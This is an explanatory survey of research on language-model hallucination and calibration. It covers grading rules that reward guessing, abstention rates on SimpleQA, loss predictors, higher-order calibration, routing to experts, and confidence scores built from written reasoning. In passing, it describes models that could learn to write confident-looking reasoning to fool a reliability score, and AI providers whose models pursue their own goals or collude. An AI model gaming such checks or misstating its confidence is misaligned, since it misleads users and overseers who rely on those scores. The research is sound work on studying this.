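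The indistinguishability theorem covers only tests up to a chosen size, and a test cannot detect a false birthday unless it contains the true one. Suppose 20% of birthday statements are about a million little-known people, divided equally among them. A small test that stores 1,000 of their birthdays could catch errors in at most 0.02% of birthday statements, which is too small a difference to matter. A larger test could catch more, but passing it would require a larger model with a loss close to the minimum over all text. Such a model would also have to contain the birthdays, which it cannot learn from a training set that omits them.

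### Experiments on facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the predicted relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it, and trained each model on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. The hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%. Miscalibration also rose, so a hallucination rate below the share of facts seen once is consistent with the bound.

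They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by giving extra weight to some training examples. This makes a model overconfident about the facts in those examples, so it less often generates statements it is uncertain about. In some cases, giving extra weight to about 6% of the examples halved the hallucination rate.

The results for neural networks were less consistent. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies in which between 15.5% and 99.8% of facts appeared once. For T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about level, but it would have kept improving under ordinary training. For two versions of GPT-2, the same late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%. The GPT-2 result is probably more relevant to current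 chatbots, most of which share GPT-2's decoder-only design.

The GPT-2 result is consistent with the theorem, which implies that a model must be miscalibrated for its hallucination rate to fall below the bound, but not that every kind of miscalibration helps. The result still casts doubt on deliberate repetition as a general remedy. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often and become worse at learning rules. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it in 2026.

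### Saying less to avoid errors

Research on language generation has found a related trade-off without using calibration. In a model that Jon Kleinberg, an early member of the Simons collaboration, introduced with Sendhil Mullainathan in 2024, an adversary chooses a language from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time. An algorithm must eventually produce only new strings that belong to the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can always do this if the list is countable, but theirs may produce only a narrow part of the language.

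*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that covers the full range must also produce invalid strings. But *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) gives an algorithm that eventually makes no errors and still covers a positive share of the language. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, 2024) finds that many forms of broad coverage become equally hard if the algorithm must eventually stop changing.

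Allowing more errors does not always increase breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs collections of languages with a fixed minimum error rate, however narrow the output, and a fixed maximum breadth, however many errors are allowed. The trade-off therefore depends on what the model has to learn. These are worst-case results about an endless stream of examples, so they do not predict how often a real chatbot will be wrong.

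### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training reduces hallucination but has not eliminated it, and Kalai and colleagues attribute its persistence to how benchmarks are scored. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer containing false information.

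"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75, and 9 points at t = 0.9. A guess has a positive expected score only if its chance of being right is above t.

Under ordinary grading, a model that is 60% sure of an answer earns 0.6 points on average by guessing. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so guessing earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 points on average and is still worthwhile. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so guessing earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and the model should abstain. Exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add the step of telling the model the penalty, so the same model can guess in a quiz and abstain when errors are more serious.

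*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Four models answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. When there was no penalty, the researchers used the second answer to help choose the better response instead of abstaining.

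The experiment demonstrates the incentive but does not measure how much developers respond to it. *Paper close reading*, a 2026 forum post on the abstract and introduction of the 2025 paper, asks why leading models hallucinate less than they used to even though their benchmark scores have kept rising. This is a good objection to the idea that benchmarks largely determine behaviour, since companies evidently also train for reliability. The 2026 paper acknowledges the decline and argues that accuracy scores make further progress harder.

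The post also suggests that human graders and reward models, which score answers during training, may contribute to hallucination by rewarding convincing falsehoods because they lack access to the truth. The 2026 paper recognises a similar problem in benchmarks, where language models used as judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, but its main theory does not cover this problem. The paper does answer the post's question about limited model capacity, by treating poor models as a separate source of error.

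### Do current models abstain?

Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. The table shows their default behaviour on SimpleQA in the 2026 experiments. The shares for the first four models are calculated from their published scores with and without a penalty, so rounding may make them wrong by about a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
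| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

GPT-5-mini scores lower than o4-mini on accuracy, although o4-mini gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of questions correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, but GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers rose to 76.7%. Its caution was therefore a response to the task that an instruction could remove.

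Knowing the penalty did not make the larger models cautious enough. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Slightly newer models show a similar spread. The website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers. These second-hand figures measure how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to get right, not on all questions.

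Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect whether a model makes up an answer. *Paper close reading* describes asking several models for Kalai's birthday and telling them to answer only if they knew it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 declined, while DeepSeek's default chat model invented a date three times in a row. DeepSeek's model said it didn't know when the prompt explicitly offered that option.

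Some developers have begun to report scores that penalise errors. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score, which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. The score favours abstaining only when a model is less than 50% sure of its answer. Kalai and colleagues consider that threshold too low for some questions, such as how much weight an elevator can carry.

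## Can anyone tell which of a model's answers to trust?

Calibration describes how often a model is right across many answers, but a reader usually has to decide whether to trust one. In a February 2026 talk to the Simons collaboration, Charlotte Peale gave two reasons why calibration is not enough for this. According to the Simons Foundation's abstract, the first is that a calibrated score does not separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model does not know, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome. The second is that a separately trained model can predict the original model's errors much better than the original model's own confidence does.

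### Predicting a model's errors

Every probability implies an estimate of its own error. If a model gives an answer a 70% chance of being right, that probability implies an expected squared loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan, Peale and colleagues (2025) study when a second model, called a loss predictor, can estimate the first model's loss more accurately.

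In the earlier example, 200 answers all score 70%, but half the medical answers and 90% of the history answers are right. The average squared loss is 0.21, which is what a score of 70% implies. But the loss is 0.29 on medicine and 0.13 on history, so a loss predictor that uses the topic gives better estimates. An auditor would also use the topic to show that the scores are wrong.

Gollakota and colleagues prove that success at either task gives success at the other. Suppose a loss predictor has an advantage of a, meaning that its squared error is lower than the self-estimate's by a. Multiplying the difference between the two estimates by 1 − 2p, where p is the model's score, gives an auditor that detects a multicalibration error of at least a/2. Conversely, an auditor of this form that detects an error of β gives a loss predictor with an advantage of at least β². In the two-topic example,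 the loss predictor's advantage is 0.0064, and the auditor built from it detects an error of 0.0064.

The factor 1 − 2p is zero at 50%, so squared loss can't reveal miscalibration there. The loss is 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong, so a model that scores every answer 50% predicts its own loss perfectly, however badly calibrated it is. Other loss functions can fail to detect miscalibration at different scores instead, so an auditor can use several to catch what one misses.

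The researchers tested the link on two public datasets, one about credit defaults with 13 subgroups and one about bank marketing with 15. They trained six kinds of model, none of them a language model, and four kinds of loss predictor. The loss predictors had a larger advantage over models with worse multicalibration, and they did best on the subgroups where a model was most miscalibrated. They gained almost nothing over logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were already well calibrated.

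A loss predictor can also use information that the original model lacked. A hospital that buys a model for reading X-rays may have doctors' notes and patient histories that the model's developer did not see. Even if the model is multicalibrated for every group that can be identified from the X-rays, the notes may reveal further errors.

### Separating ignorance from chance

Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. The X-ray may be ambiguous, so that doctors would split evenly. Or it may be clear to any doctor, but the model cannot tell which X-rays show that a cast is needed. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* to show that ordinary data, with one label per X-ray, cannot distinguish the two situations, because half the labels are positive in both.

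A second independent label is enough to tell ambiguous X-rays from clear ones, because two doctors disagree half the time when the X-rays are ambiguous and always agree when they are clear.

Ahdritz and colleagues have the model predict a mixture of probabilities instead of a single one. For ambiguous X-rays, it should predict "certainly 50%". For X-rays that are clear but that the model cannot read, it should predict "either 0% or 100%, equally likely". The model is higher-order calibrated if, among all cases that receive the same mixture, the true probabilities are distributed as the mixture describes. The average uncertainty of the probabilities in the mixture is then the aleatoric part of the total uncertainty, and the rest is epistemic. They prove that the aleatoric part matches the real randomness, averaged over the cases that receive the same prediction.

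Two labels per case are enough to estimate the average of one common measure of uncertainty, 4p(1 − p), which is 1 at p = 50% and 0 at certainty. Two independent labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average uncertainty is twice the rate of disagreement. Recovering the whole mixture takes more labels. For yes-or-no outcomes, using k labels per case adds an error of up to 1/√k, so limiting this error to 0.1 could take 100 labels per case.

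Ahdritz and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 small photographs that at least 50 people each had labelled. Its estimates of aleatoric uncertainty improved with more labels per image, and using more than two made a significant difference. Images with mostly epistemic uncertainty tended to show objects at odd angles or closely cropped, but people recognised them easily. Images with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were usually blurred or ambiguous. A developer could fix epistemic uncertainty with more training data, but not aleatoric uncertainty.

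The method cannot divide the uncertainty in a survival forecast, because no patient can have a second independent outcome. It suits tasks where several people can judge the same item, or where a small model learns from a large one that can answer the same question repeatedly.

### When to ask a stronger model or a person

The distinction matters when a cheap model can pass a question to an expert, either a more expensive model or a human. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) compares three actions. Using the cheap model's answer incurs that answer's expected loss. Asking the expert incurs a fee plus the loss that even an expert cannot avoid. Declining to answer incurs a fixed penalty.

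In the X-ray example, the model's 50% prediction has an expected squared loss of 0.25 whether the X-rays are ambiguous or clear to an expert. Suppose that asking the expert adds 0.05 to the loss and that declining to answer gives a loss of 0.20. If the X-rays are ambiguous, the expert's expected loss is also 0.25, so asking brings the total to 0.30 and the system should decline. If the X-rays are clear to the expert, the total is only 0.05 and the system should ask. A system that uses only the model's confidence has to make the same choice in both cases.

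Peale and colleagues prove that their router, given a higher-order calibrated predictor, does nearly as well as the best router that sees only the cheap model's prediction. This holds for any proper loss and any fee or penalty, without retraining. The theorem covers classification tasks, and its main version assumes the expert knows the true probabilities. Peale acknowledges Simons collaboration funding for the work, and three of her four co-authors are at Apple.

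On synthetic data, the router clearly beat one based on total uncertainty. On three real datasets, one of images and two about whether one sentence follows from another, separating the kinds of uncertainty added little once the cheap model was calibrated, because the inputs the model had learned least about were mostly ones people also disagreed on. Ordinary calibration is therefore the sensible first step for a team building such a system today. The router did have advantages on the real data. It kept its performance when the loss function changed, while a router trained for one loss got worse, and on one of the language datasets, having all three actions available beat having only two.

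### Confidence scores for language models

Chatbots often guess because benchmarks reward guessing, but a reliable confidence score for each answer would let readers decide which answers to ignore. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) were the first to build such scores with multicalibration, in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. Aaron Roth wrote the paper with three researchers at Amazon's cloud-computing division. They wanted the score to be trustworthy in Roth's sense, meaning that users do best by acting as if it were correct.

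A lender can group people by columns in its data, such as age and income, but a chatbot prompt has no such columns. Detommaso and colleagues create groups by clustering prompts with similar meanings and by having the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. A procedure like that of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues then corrects an initial confidence score within the groups, using answers that people have marked as good or bad.

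When a group is small, the procedure may find only a handful of answers with a particular score and fit the noise in them. Detommaso and colleagues therefore let it correct all of a group's answers above or below a given score at once. Across several models and question sets, the resulting scores were more accurate and better calibrated within groups than those of existing methods.

### Clues in the written reasoning

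Answers on the same topic can still differ in reliability. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) add groups based on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU and MMLU-Pro) and two sets of short factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA).

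The initial score comes from asking Qwen whether its answer is correct and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False". Clustering the questions gives 27 to 42 topics per set. A second model, Gemma4-31B, then reads only the reasoning and answers ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contains expressions of uncertainty, at least two answers treated as plausible, a retracted claim or an independent check of a step.

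In computer security, the researchers looked at answers that scored between 70% and 80% after correction by topic. The average score was 76.1%, close to the 74.7% of answers that were right. But only 50.0% were right where the model had weighed several plausible answers in its reasoning, compared with 90.6% of the rest, even though the average score was about 76% in both groups. The published rates imply groups of 34 and 53 answers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

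The table shows the squared loss on questions the researchers set aside. The second row, calculated from Qwen's accuracy, shows what the loss would be if every answer got the same score.

| Score | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Qwen's overall accuracy, for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Corrected without groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
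| Corrected by topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Corrected by reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Corrected by both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the loss by 4.5% on PopQA and by 11.3% to 15.0% on the other three sets. Calibration within topics stayed about the same. On the exam questions, most of the improvement came from the groups. Correcting Qwen's own judgment without them barely improved on a fixed score, so that judgment contained little usable information about which answers were right.

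Adding the reasoning groups still lowered the loss on all four sets when the smaller Qwen3-4B read the reasoning, though usually by less than with the larger model. Even counting hedging words and measuring the length of the reasoning helped somewhat. But extra groups may not help. Fedorova and colleagues construct an example in which an added group leads the procedure to give three different cases the same score and then stop, because the remaining error is within the tolerance.

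They also keep the score out of the model's training. The method needs only a statistical link between features of the written reasoning and errors, so it can work even if the reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. If training rewarded high scores, the model could learn to write confident reasoning without becoming more accurate, which would break that link. Other kinds of training could weaken it, so developers would need to recheck the scores after each update.

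A confidence score can do well on standard measures without depending on the answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a score that reflects only how hard the question is. It was almost perfectly calibrated and did well at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but it gave every answer to the same question the same score. They also tested ten real methods on 11 language models. Most methods' scores stayed steady when the wording of a prompt or answer changed, but they often stayed steady when the answer's meaning changed too.

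Topics share this weakness because they depend only on the question, while the reasoning is specific to each response. But Fedorova and colleagues used one response per question, so their experiment does not show whether the score can be used to choose between two answers to the same question.

### Working with advanced AI

An AI system more capable than its user may still lack information that the user has. Natalie Collina found that a doctor and an AI system can predict better together than either could alone. Her result requires repeated interaction between them and assumes that the AI system shares the doctor's goal of an accurate diagnosis. The guarantee holds for any distribution of cases, and she compares their predictions with benchmarks that use the information of both.

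In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption and consider several AI providers with their own goals. They assume instead that some weighted combination of the providers' goals is close to the user's. Suppose three drug companies each offer a medical model that values the patient's health but adds a bonus of 0.3 when the doctor prescribes the company's own drug. Averaged over the three models, each company's drug gets the same bonus of 0.1, so the average ranks the drugs as the doctor would. A generic drug that none of the companies sells would get no bonus, so the average would undervalue it by 0.1 relative to the others.

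Each provider first commits to a way of conducting conversations, much as a company fixes a model before release. Collina and colleagues then study Nash equilibria, in which no provider can gain by changing its approach alone. They prove three results:

- If a perfectly aligned model could lead the user to her best action, she does equally well in every equilibrium. She must know how each model behaves, consult all of them and respond optimally.
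- If she simply reports her current estimates honestly and usually picks the action that looks best, she still does nearly as well. This requires that an aligned model could teach her the approximate value of every action.
- If she tests all the providers and then uses only the best one, she does nearly as well without any assumption about how the information is distributed.

To see why the third result holds, suppose the user did much worse than she would with an aligned model. Her goal is close to a weighted combination of the providers' goals, so at least one provider would also prefer the aligned outcome. That provider could offer an aligned model and win her business, so the original situation was not an equilibrium. The argument considers providers that act separately and does not rule out collusion.

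To test the assumption about goals, the researchers had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios and then repeat the task under up to 100 rewordings of its instructions. A weighted combination of the reworded versions matched the original judgments much better than any single version. They found the same with film ratings and real answers to opinion polls. The best combination can never fit worse than the best single version, since it could put all its weight on that version, so only the size of the improvement is informative. Rewordings of one prompt are also likely to err in different directions, but if all providers trained their models on similar data and made the same mistake, no weighting would remove it.

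### If the questions change

All the methods for scoring answers learn from past cases, and the cases may change after a model's release. Multicalibration offers some protection against this. Gollakota and colleagues list adaptation to new data among its established uses, and the basic reason follows from its definition. If 90% of the questions become medical, the two-topic model will be right 54% of the time, but its uncorrected scores will still average 70%. Scores corrected to 50% for medicine and 90% for history will average 54%, with no new labels.

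This works only if the auditors can express the change and if accuracy within each group stays the same. If the new medical questions are harder, or belong to a topic missing from the old data, the guarantee no longer applies. A large shift towards a group that used to be rare also magnifies any small error the tolerance allowed.

Fedorova and colleagues tested larger changes by fitting the correction on one question set and using it on another, in all 12 possible directions. Corrections that used both topic and reasoning groups beat those that used topic groups alone every time, and beat the uncorrected scores 11 times. The exception was the move from PopQA, where Qwen is right 21% of the time, to MMLU, where it is right 83% of the time, and the correction raised the loss from 0.233 to 0.269. Reasoning groups alone usually transferred best, perhaps because signs of doubt mean much the same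 on any subject. In every direction, though, the transferred correction did worse than one fitted on the new questions. The experiment used the same language model throughout, so it does not show what happens when a developer replaces the model.

### If nobody can mark the answers

Fitting a score requires answers that someone has marked as right or wrong. Marking them correctly becomes harder as models take on questions that experts cannot reliably judge. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the judges approve all of these plus 10 convincing wrong ones. A score of 70% would match the judges' approval rate but be 10 points too high.

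Some answers can eventually be checked against what happens, such as whether a forecast comes true or a patient recovers. Fedorova and colleagues suggest using online versions of multicalibration, which update as such results arrive. They also suggest using a language model to judge answers, but warn that its standards may differ from people's. Xia and colleagues offer tests that need no labels, because they check whether a score changes when the meaning of an answer does. These tests can show that a score is bad, but not that a score of 70% is correct.

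The other methods in this section have the same problem. Higher-order calibration needs several labels per case, and experts who share a mistaken belief will agree with each other, which makes the uncertainty look smaller than it is. The user in Collina and colleagues' third result must be able to measure how well each provider serves her. The objection still holds for questions that nobody can check even later.

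### If the auditors miss the error

Multicalibration can protect only against errors that the chosen auditors can detect. For example, the computer-security scores passed a check by topic but failed once the auditors could read the reasoning.

Auditors can be trained instead of listed by hand. Gollakota and colleagues propose training a loss predictor with any standard regression software and checking whether it estimates the model's loss more accurately than the model itself does. If so, the difference between the two estimates identifies the cases where the model's scores are wrong. The loss predictor can also use expert notes or the internal representations of another large model, so the audit can improve as better tools appear.

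A failed search is less conclusive than a successful one, because the scores may be sound or the loss predictor may be too weak or lack the relevant information. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast search method works in every case. The search is hardest when the model is much more capable than its auditors, because its errors may then follow patterns that only a system of similar ability could recognise.
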